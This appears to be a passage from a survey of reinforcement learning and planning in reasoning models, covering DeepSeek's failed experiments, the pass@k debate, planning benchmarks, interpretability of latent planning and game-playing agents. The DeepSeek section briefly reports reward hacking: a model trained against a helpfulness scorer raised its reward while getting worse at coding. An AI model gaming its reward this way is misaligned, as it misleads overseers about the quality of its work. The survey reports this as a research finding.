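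Eric Jang, the guest on that episode, later corrected his own account of the problem. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains that the environment gives one score for the full answer, and training applies the resulting advantage to every token. In its simplest form, the update to the model is

$$\hat g = A(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $T$ is its length in tokens, and each term of the sum is the change in the weights $\theta$ that would make token $y_t$ more likely. Some researchers describe the whole answer as a single action and others treat each token as an action. With one reward at the end, Jang shows, the two descriptions lead to exactly the same update.

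Scoring each step separately and scoring the whole chain give different results once there are rewards along the way. Suppose a chain has three steps that score 1, 1 and 0. A token in the third step can't have affected the first two scores, so scoring the steps separately credits it with 0. Scoring the whole chain credits it with 2, and the extra 2 is noise. Jang had said on the podcast that scoring the steps separately made the updates noisier. He later corrected this, saying that it makes them less noisy and that developers still score whole answers because they have no good way to score single tokens. For example, a test result applies to the code as a whole.

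Longer answers make the update noisier. The random variation in the update includes a term for each token and a term for each pair of tokens. An answer of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, or about 40 million for a chain of 9,000 tokens. In the worst case, where the pairs all vary together, the noise grows with the square of the length.

### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried to get guidance at each step. Guo and colleagues describe the two experiments in their supplement, under "Unsuccessful Attempts".

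One attempt used process reward models, which score each step of a chain. The team ran into three difficulties. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, a model trained against a scoring network will find answers that score well without being good, so the scoring network needs retraining, which takes more compute and complicates the rest of training. Guo and colleagues saw this when they trained with a network that scored helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

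The other experiment copied AlphaZero more directly. The team prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over the steps, with a value model that they had trained beforehand. They trained the language model and the value model on the answers that the search found, then repeated the process. It didn't scale, for reasons that match the two jobs AlphaZero's network does in a search:

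- **Breadth.** A Go position allows at most 361 moves, and the policy narrows these to a few. There is no list of the possible next steps in an argument. The team limited the number of continuations at each point, and the search then got stuck on the best of a poor selection.
- **Depth.** AlphaZero can stop a line early because its value estimate is good. Guo and colleagues found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to judge unfinished reasoning, and since it guided every step of the search, its errors spoiled the answers that both models then learned from.

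AlphaZero avoids this circularity because the results of finished games correct its value estimates, and positions near the end of a game are easy to judge. But an unfinished solution that is one line from success may look the same as one that is one line from failure.

The team did not rule out either method. Process reward models were good at choosing among finished answers, and tree search improved answers when paired with a value model trained in advance. But the loop that gave AlphaZero its strength, in which search and the network improve each other, did not work. Researchers have since returned to both methods.

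### New reasoning, or better odds?

Go programs that train by self-play find moves that nobody taught them, and many researchers assumed that thinking models similarly find new ways to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption using pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is correct. The study compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO on maths problems, and included similar tests on code and on questions about images.

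The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the pretrained models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of university-level science problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a pretrained model has a 3% chance of solving each of two questions, and after training it has a 90% chance on the first and none on the second. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the pretrained model has a 98% chance of solving each question, while the trained model can solve only the first.

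Lucky guesses could inflate the pretrained models' scores. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the questions that models rarely solved. On a set of grade-school problems, the pretrained model had reached the right answer to 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. The AIME sample was much smaller, with sound chains for five of six clear cases. Code is better evidence, because a program that passes all its tests is almost never a guess, and the same pattern appeared there.

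They conclude that current training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and that it can reduce the range of problems the model can solve. GRPO may explain why. If the model solves a question once in 200 attempts, about 92% of its groups of 16 contain no right answer, and it learns nothing from those groups. Training mostly improves results on questions the model can already solve fairly often, and the model may lose its rare routes to other answers.

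DeepSeek's results partly agree. Guo and colleagues write that the pretrained model could already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. In early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve, and the chains became longer and more repetitive. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and 73% when trained instead to imitate chains written by R1. Yue and colleagues likewise found that learning from a stronger model's chains can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

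R1-Zero might also have picked up its style of reasoning from OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many of their answers. To test this, the team applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter maths model released before o1 existed. It reached 22% on AIME 2024, compared with 8% for the ordinary chat version of that model. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model's reasoning without chains from a thinking model to copy.

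The dispute depends partly on what counts as new. A Go network that plays at random could produce any brilliant game, so it isn't enough that the pretrained model could have written the answer eventually. Yue and colleagues concede this and base their argument on a realistic number of attempts, at most about a thousand. But one good answer in a thousand is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is, so a model that gives the answer most of the time has gained something, whether or not we call it new reasoning.

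The experiment also covers only fairly small models and particular training runs, so it doesn't establish a limit on what the method can do. Yue and colleagues suggest larger training runs, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in contrast, that training with a curriculum, which usually orders problems from easier to harder, can take a model beyond what its pretrained version could do. This could plausibly help with the weakness in GRPO, since a model that has mastered easier problems may get at least one of its 16 attempts right on a harder one, and the group would then provide a training signal.

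### Thinking time as a setting

A thinking model uses its test-time compute mainly to write a longer chain of thought, and it learns during training how long the chain should be. Asked for 1 + 1, R1 writes fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning. On a set of 2024 maths contests, Guo and colleagues found that it averaged 8,793 tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. R1 sometimes wrote far more than a simple question needed.

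AlphaZero's search uses a fixed formula to choose which branch to simulate next, while in a thinking model the network itself chooses whether to use the next thousand tokens to check a result, to try another method, or to stop.

Commercial models in late 2026 often let the user choose how much of this compute to use, through a thinking mode that can be switched off or an effort setting with several levels. OpenAI used such a setting as early as 2024, when it tested o1 at the maximum level. A developer can build one by having the software end the chain after a certain number of tokens, or by training the model to write longer or shorter chains on request. A fair comparison between models must state the setting, because results depend on it, just as a chess rating depends on the time allowed per move.

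Compute can also go into more answers, and the two uses add up. These are the scores on AIME 2024:

| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score of 25% on the 2024 contest problems, though together they used more tokens than a single answer from R1, which scored 62%. Guo and colleagues explain that separate answers can't build on one another, while in a long chain the model can return to an earlier mistake. But R1 also sometimes got trapped in a wrong line of reasoning, and starting again helped. For 90% of the AIME questions, at least one of its 64 answers was right.

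Generating more answers helps only if there is a way to choose among them. When OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 of o1's answers, accuracy on the AIME rose to 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further in programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model earned 213 points when test cases and a learned score were used to choose which programs to submit, compared with about 156 if the programs had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362 without any selection beforehand, above the gold medal threshold, because the contest's own tests picked out the best programs.

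## Do thinking models plan? Evidence from 2024 to 2026

A thinking model's chain of thought often reads like a search, with candidate moves, likely replies and backtracking. Researchers have tested whether the model is planning by checking its answers to planning problems, analysing the text of its reasoning, and examining the activity inside the network.

### The claim that language models can't plan

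In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems for language models. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver turns one set of stacks into another by moving one block at a time. These problems had at most five blocks and could be solved in at most 16 moves, but the models of the time often failed them. The models failed almost all of them when the meaningful words were replaced with arbitrary ones.

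In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves and doubted claims that they can check their own plans. They thought people had confused knowing roughly what a plan looks like with producing one that works. A model may know that a trip involves booking a hotel and still put the booking after the arrival. The researchers proposed having the model suggest plans and a separate program, guaranteed to be correct, check them. Valmeekam's team later found that o1 did much better than earlier models but still didn't plan reliably.

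### Language models against classical planners

Results from the strongest models have since overturned that conclusion. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) compares language models with classical planners, which are programs that take a formal description of the objects, possible actions, starting situation and goal, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

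Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The domains included Blocksworld, Sokoban, running an elevator, directing planetary rovers, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. Each language model got one attempt per problem, without tools, and a program checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. Any valid plan counted, however long.

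The team also made a scrambled version of every problem by replacing the names of all objects, actions and relationships with random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, which uses only a problem's formal structure.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
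| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more of the 360 problems than the best planner, with one attempt at each, so it is safer to call the two equally good overall, though they did well on different problems. Gemini solved 44 of the sandwich problems and Scorpion Maidu 23, but all the planners solved every elevator problem while Gemini missed nine. Gemini also did worse on the rovers (16 against 31) and on Sokoban (15 against 22).

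The scrambled problems test whether a model is just reusing familiar solutions. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised a scrambled domain anyway, for example by noticing that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban. It consistently recognised four domains but never the other four, where it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 when the names were normal. Memory of similar problems therefore can't explain most of its success.

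Classical planners still have large advantages over language models. They ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A language model also offers no guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan if one exists. Kambhampati and colleagues were right that a separate checker is needed wherever a bad plan would do serious harm. Classical planners also remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues.

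### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that thinking models fail when problems get complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

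"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared thinking models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, with versions that didn't think first. On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and on medium ones thinking helped. On hard ones both kinds scored close to zero. As puzzles approached the difficulty where the thinking models failed, those models also wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help.

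Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but Apple counted every failure on those versions against the models.

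Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the length of the required answer. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the list of moves from getting too long. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were nearly always right, though he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

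Output length is only part of the explanation. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks, but most models failed before 9. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length explained the failures by having Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still struggled at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often repeating legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

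On solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, because very few sequences of moves work, so puzzles with longer solutions weren't necessarily harder.

The Tower of Hanoi isn't a good test of planning because a simple rule gives the next move, so the solver has no alternatives to weigh. The failures show that these models made mistakes when carrying out a long procedure, but they are weak evidence about whether the models look ahead. Newer models make such mistakes less often. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem.

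### Where longer reasoning helps

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,040 questions of eight kinds to examine whether planning is a single ability. Some concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what the situation will be after an action. Others concern everything that could happen, such as whether any sequence of actions can bring about a given situation, or what every successful plan must pass through.

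They fitted statistical models from educational testing, which estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model that fitted best for its complexity had two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and two difficulties, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

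Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds a question's first difficulty by 2, and its second ability falls short of the second difficulty by 2. Its chance of a correct answer is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. Raising the first ability by another 2 increases the chance only to 12%.

The first ability determined performance on questions about single steps, and it rose with model size and longer reasoning. The second, which determined performance on questions about what is reachable, hardly changed. Among the Qwen3.5 models, chain of thought raised the first ability by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. Giving the model a scratchpad of files to record visited situations and dead ends didn't improve the second ability either.

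To find the cause, Huang and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a verified list of every reachable situation. Its accuracy on one type of reachability question rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly or missed situations. This suggests the model can use the results of an exhaustive search but can't carry one out. The verified list didn't help at all on questions about what every plan must pass through, so the evidence there is less clear.

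Huang and colleagues tested only open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. Their finding is also compatible with good planning scores, because a plan needs only one route to the goal, while showing that a situation is unreachable means ruling out every route.

### Search trees in chains of thought

Scores don't reveal how a model chose its actions. To study that, Chen and colleagues ran a four-in-a-row tournament between 27 language models, with four games for each pair. The game is rarer online than chess or Go, so the models were less likely to be playing from memory. The companies behind 13 of the models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 chains of thought that the other 14 wrote in 1,092 games. Those 14 include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi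 K2 and OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-5 read each chain and wrote out its search tree. Suppose a chain includes a move in row 2, column 4, with two replies to it, and a mention of row 0, column 3 as an alternative. Its tree has two first moves, one of which has two replies beneath it. The instructions allowed only moves named in the chain. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5's trees with trees a person drew from 140 chains. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right for 98.6% of the chains and the entire tree right for 75%. It missed moves about as often as it added them, so the method probably didn't make the trees look shallower than they were.

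The models' search trees averaged 1.78 plies deep, and those of the deepest-searching model averaged 3.48. Most chains hardly got past the opponent's first reply. Earlier research put people's depth in this game at 4 to 6 plies, increasing with skill. That comparison is rough, because the researchers had to infer people's search trees from the moves they played.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more at the higher of two effort settings, which is good evidence that the extra reasoning caused the improvement. Considering more first moves helped, but once Chen and colleagues accounted for this breadth, depth had no detectable effect on winning (p = 0.82).

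They then tested whether the deeper parts of the trees influenced the models' choice of move. They built simulated players that used the same scoring formula in different ways, and checked which best predicted the language models' moves. Three were the kinds introduced at the start: a myopic player, a full-tree player that ran minimax, and a "discount" player that mixed the other two players' scores. The fourth, a "no-tree" player, scored every legal move and ignored the chain of thought.

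The no-tree player predicted worst, so the trees contained information about the choice. The myopic player predicted moves better than the full-tree player for all 13 models that had written enough trees to analyse. When only one of the two predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic player 1,236 times and the full-tree player 512 times. The discount player's weight on deeper moves was close to zero for every model. People playing the same game had shown the opposite pattern, with the tree-search player predicting their moves better.

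Researchers had designed the scoring formula to fit human play, so Chen and colleagues checked whether it had caused the result. They repeated the analysis with a more general formula that made no assumptions about which patterns matter, and the myopic player still fitted better for every model. The weight on deeper moves stayed at zero for 10 of the 13 models, but it was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so some models may make limited use of deeper moves.

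### Cutting paragraphs out of the reasoning

A good prediction doesn't prove what caused a move, so the team edited the chains of thought of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the first move it discussed and by how far ahead it looked. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the edited chain back to the model, and had it choose a move without thinking further. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since a model could simply copy its answer from those. The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models:

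| What they removed besides the final decision | From the chosen move's analysis | From the longest analysis of another move |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except paragraphs about only the first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| All except paragraphs about only the first move or only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

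Deleting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the chain of thought does matter. But the paragraphs that discussed only the first move were nearly enough to restore the original choice.

This test can miss the influence of deeper analysis. A paragraph that calls a move strong may state the conclusion of a deeper analysis from a few lines earlier, and the model can still rely on that conclusion after the analysis is deleted. The fitted players are better evidence, because if deeper analysis had shaped those conclusions, the full-tree player should have predicted the moves better.

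The study covers one small game. Its biggest gap is that it leaves out closed models, which were among the strongest available in 2025. Nobody outside the companies that make them can run the same analysis on their full chains of thought. The result also doesn't rule out that language models can use deeper lookahead. The model that Schultz and colleagues trained on written minimax trees played better as its trees grew.

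Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might write out lookahead but not use it. Models may be bad at passing scores back up a tree when the relevant text is scattered through a long chain of thought. They may have learned to use rules of thumb instead, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Or they may have learned that their predictions several moves ahead are unreliable, in which case ignoring them is sensible. Training may also contribute, because it rewards every paragraph of a successful chain, including those that did not affect the choice.

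### Planning inside the network

A model could also plan without writing the plan down. The best-known example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

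In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use results like this one to set a stricter standard for what they call latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning. Being able to read a future word from the network's activity isn't enough, because the model may not use that information, just as a game agent may not use information that a probe can pick up.

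In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to represent the noun before it chooses between "a" and "an". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. The two smallest always wrote "a". The same models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog", getting the sum right and the verb wrong. Hanna and Ameisen found activity representing "accountant" inside the networks just before the article. Removing this activity made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying it by five in cases where a model had failed made the model much better.

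Longer-range planning was weaker. When the researchers changed the activity that represented the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the largest model ended its second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words in between didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. In a minority of couplets, the larger models seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

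Other studies have asked how widespread this is:

- Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It finished with "a crunchy habit", but the activity for "habit" began to matter only at the last word, so the model was improvising. On programming tasks it sometimes planned. In one, it was already preparing the "1" that would tell a sorting command which column to use, and suppressing that made it close the bracket early and fail the test.
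- Maar, Paperno, McDougall and Nanda, in *What's the plan?* (2026), added activity patterns for one rhyme to models that were about to produce another, in four model families with up to 32 billion parameters. In most of the models the rhyme could be changed at the last word of the first line, but not at the line break after it.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran 14 models on pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear", and copied activity from one run into the other.

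Ma and Rui's results show why decoding isn't enough to show that a model plans. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break. But copying the activity there changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 67% of the time. It worked at most 7% of the time in the other 13, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, so size alone doesn't produce this kind of planning. Those 13 models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, which they could look back at when writing the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

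None of this work establishes that a model compares alternatives internally, as a planner should. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, come closest. They compressed a network's activity into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes at one point reveal about those at another. Before writing an answer, the models held information about correct continuations that they didn't use. They also held information about later words when a task required looking further ahead, and mostly about the next word when it didn't. These results are averages over many inputs and don't show that the unused continuations influenced the choice.

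Hanna and Ameisen think ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers and has to continue from whatever it wrote. That would make thinking models more likely to plan internally than the models in these experiments, but this is still a hypothesis.

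### Long plans from short lookahead

A model can rival the best planners even though open models make little use of lookahead, partly because many planning problems have a general strategy that removes the need to search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the target stacks from the bottom up. This takes more moves than necessary, but it always works and doesn't require comparing possible plans. The model does need to track where every block is for hundreds of steps, which is close to the step-by-step ability that Huang and colleagues found to improve with longer reasoning.

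A myopic player can also be strong if it judges positions well. In four-in-a-row, an opponent's unblocked three in a row means a loss on the next move, so a score that penalises it already accounts for that move. Chen and colleagues found that models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more games. AlphaGo Zero's network, which played strongly even without search, is an extreme case. Considering many first moves and judging each one well is still planning by the definition used here, but only one ply deep.

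The chain of thought may also help more when mistakes are easy to detect. In Apple's puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried incorrect solutions before finding a correct one later in the chain, so exploring did affect its answer. A puzzle solution either obeys the rules or breaks them, whereas a line of play in four-in-a-row usually stops at an unfinished position that the model still has to score. If that score is unreliable, the model has a reason to ignore it.

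Strategy and judgement aren't enough for every problem. In Sokoban, for example, the solver has to look ahead before committing to a push. The chess network Leela can find the right line internally and still play something else, and a language model might do the same in its text. Sokoban would be a good game for repeating the paragraph-deleting test, because the consequences of a push can lie far ahead and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of its Sokoban problems.

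## Language models as game players, and the goals they pursue, 2025–2026

A model can see a whole planning puzzle or four-in-a-row board in a single prompt, but in a long video game the player sees one screen at a time, has to remember where it has been, and works towards goals it may not reach for days. From early 2025, developers had general-purpose language models play such games, and the results depended heavily on the **harness**, the software around the model that supplies its observations, memory and tools.

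### Pokémon

In *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025), Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the eight gym leaders in Pokémon Red. An earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, never got out of the house where the game begins. The harness gave Claude images of the screen, functions for pressing buttons, and a simple memory. The memory was essential because tens of thousands of actions produce far more text than a model can take in at once.

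Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, in a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. According to Google's technical report on the model, the first complete run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept adjusting the harness. A second run, with the harness fixed, took about 406 hours. The harness did three jobs for the model:

- **Observation.** Gemini was bad at reading Game Boy screens, so the software took information from the game's memory and wrote it out as text, including a map of the places the player had seen.
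- **Memory.** The software regularly had the model condense its history into a summary.
- **Tools.** Separate copies of Gemini, with their own prompts, worked out routes across the map and solved puzzles about pushing boulders.

The routes and boulder puzzles are the parts of the game most like Sokoban. For these, the model did its lookahead in text, in a separate call devoted only to that task.

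The summaries also carried the model's goals. Google's report describes runs in which false information got into the summary and the list of goals, and the model kept pursuing something impossible. At one point Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard. Later remakes of the game require tea, but the original doesn't have it. AlphaZero couldn't have made this kind of mistake, because its goal was in the program's code.

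These runs are weak evidence about which company's model is better, because each used a different harness. Comparing runs by a single developer is more useful. In August 2025, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red on another independent developer's stream in about 6,500 steps, roughly a third as many as o3 had needed.

### Chess, Werewolf and poker in Game Arena

Board games make fairer contests because every model can get the same position in the same form. Google's data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena in August 2025 to run such contests. It began with a chess knockout between eight models, which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* described as a showcase for the real ranking, in which every model plays every other many times. According to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5 to 0.5 in the match for third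 place.

For the ranking, the models received text only. They had no tools, nothing checked whether their moves were legal, and each pair played at least 40 games, according to the organisers' statement on Chessdom.

The Spectator's chess column noticed that the games often opened sensibly, presumably because the models were repeating known moves, and that serious errors came later. In one game from the final, o3 and Grok 4 followed a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence for ten moves. On move 11, o3 pushed its king's pawn, which opened a long diagonal. Grok 4 put a bishop on that diagonal, attacking o3's queen and threatening the rook stuck behind it. o3 still won the game, though it could have avoided the mistake by looking one ply beyond its own move.

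*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* reported that Stockfish had recently passed a rating of 3,700 and described the language models as still far from the leading engines.

The gap probably comes from training rather than the kind of network. The model that Schultz and colleagues trained only on games was far stronger, even without search. In *ChessArena*, a small general model, Qwen3-8B, improved substantially after further training on chess and came close to much larger reasoning models. Developers have had little reason to train their general models on chess. Both sets of contests predate the models of late 2026, which may do much better.

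Game Arena has since added two games with hidden information, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to one side, and everyone else tries to identify them by talking and voting. On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that both models noticed when players' votes didn't match their statements, and used this to win over their teammates. Unlike in Cicero, the language model both chooses the moves and does the talking.

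### ARC-AGI-3: games that don't state their goal

A language model playing chess or Pokémon has already been trained on the rules, opening theory and walkthroughs. The ARC Prize Foundation built its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to remove this advantage, using games that nobody had seen before. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as turn-based interactive environments. The agent gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to explore, build a model of how the game responds to its actions, and work out which outcomes count as success.

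Suppose a grid contains a few coloured shapes and the agent can press four buttons. It may find that one button moves a small square, that the square stops at dark cells, and that touching a certain shape changes another shape's colour. It still has to guess that making two shapes match will finish the level. Later levels keep these rules and add new ones.

The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. According to *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games that works with images, the comparison is with people playing for the first time:

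1. A level earns 100% if the agent finishes it in as many actions as the human baseline, up to 115% if it uses fewer, and part of the credit if it uses more.
2. An unfinished level earns nothing.
3. Later levels carry more weight.
4. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished.

Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. An agent that finishes only the first two, faster than people do, and earns 115% on both would average 57.5% over the whole game. Its score is capped at 50% because those two levels carry half the total weight. Fast play on one level can make up for slow play on another, but not for an unfinished level.

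This scoring penalises the way earlier game agents learned. DQN needed millions of frames to get good at one Atari game, and an agent that finished an ARC-AGI-3 level only after thousands of random presses would score close to zero. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written before ARC-AGI-3 launched, describes the measure as a way to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Under the benchmark's scoring, this means the model finished every level and on the whole needed no more actions than a first-time human player.

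That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, so the adapted setup accounted for nearly 30 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The standard scores are the right basis for comparing the two models. The adapted score is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because a setup that handles memory badly, for instance, may hide an ability the model has.

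The cause of the early failures is less clear. The games are presented as pictures or grids, and a model might reason well about a game it can't see properly. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this with five new games written as short strings of text, each copying the logic of a public ARC-AGI-3 game as closely as possible. People were more efficient than models on the originals but not on these versions, so some of their advantage probably came from eyesight and spatial sense. But the copies weren't exact, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature, and people may find strings of characters awkward to play with.

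### A goal in words

In most of the game programs described so far, the goal came from a single reward, and the program could pursue no other. A language model is trained on rewards for many tasks, such as answering maths questions, writing code and replying politely, and someone later gives it a goal like "finish Pokémon Red" in a prompt. It may never have earned a reward for playing Pokémon. The prompt has to steer a network shaped by other tasks, which raises the questions of how hard the model works at the goal it was given and whether it is also pursuing another.

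In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has, since a poor result may come from a lack of skill. They test those abilities separately on small subtasks, predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compare this prediction with its actual performance.

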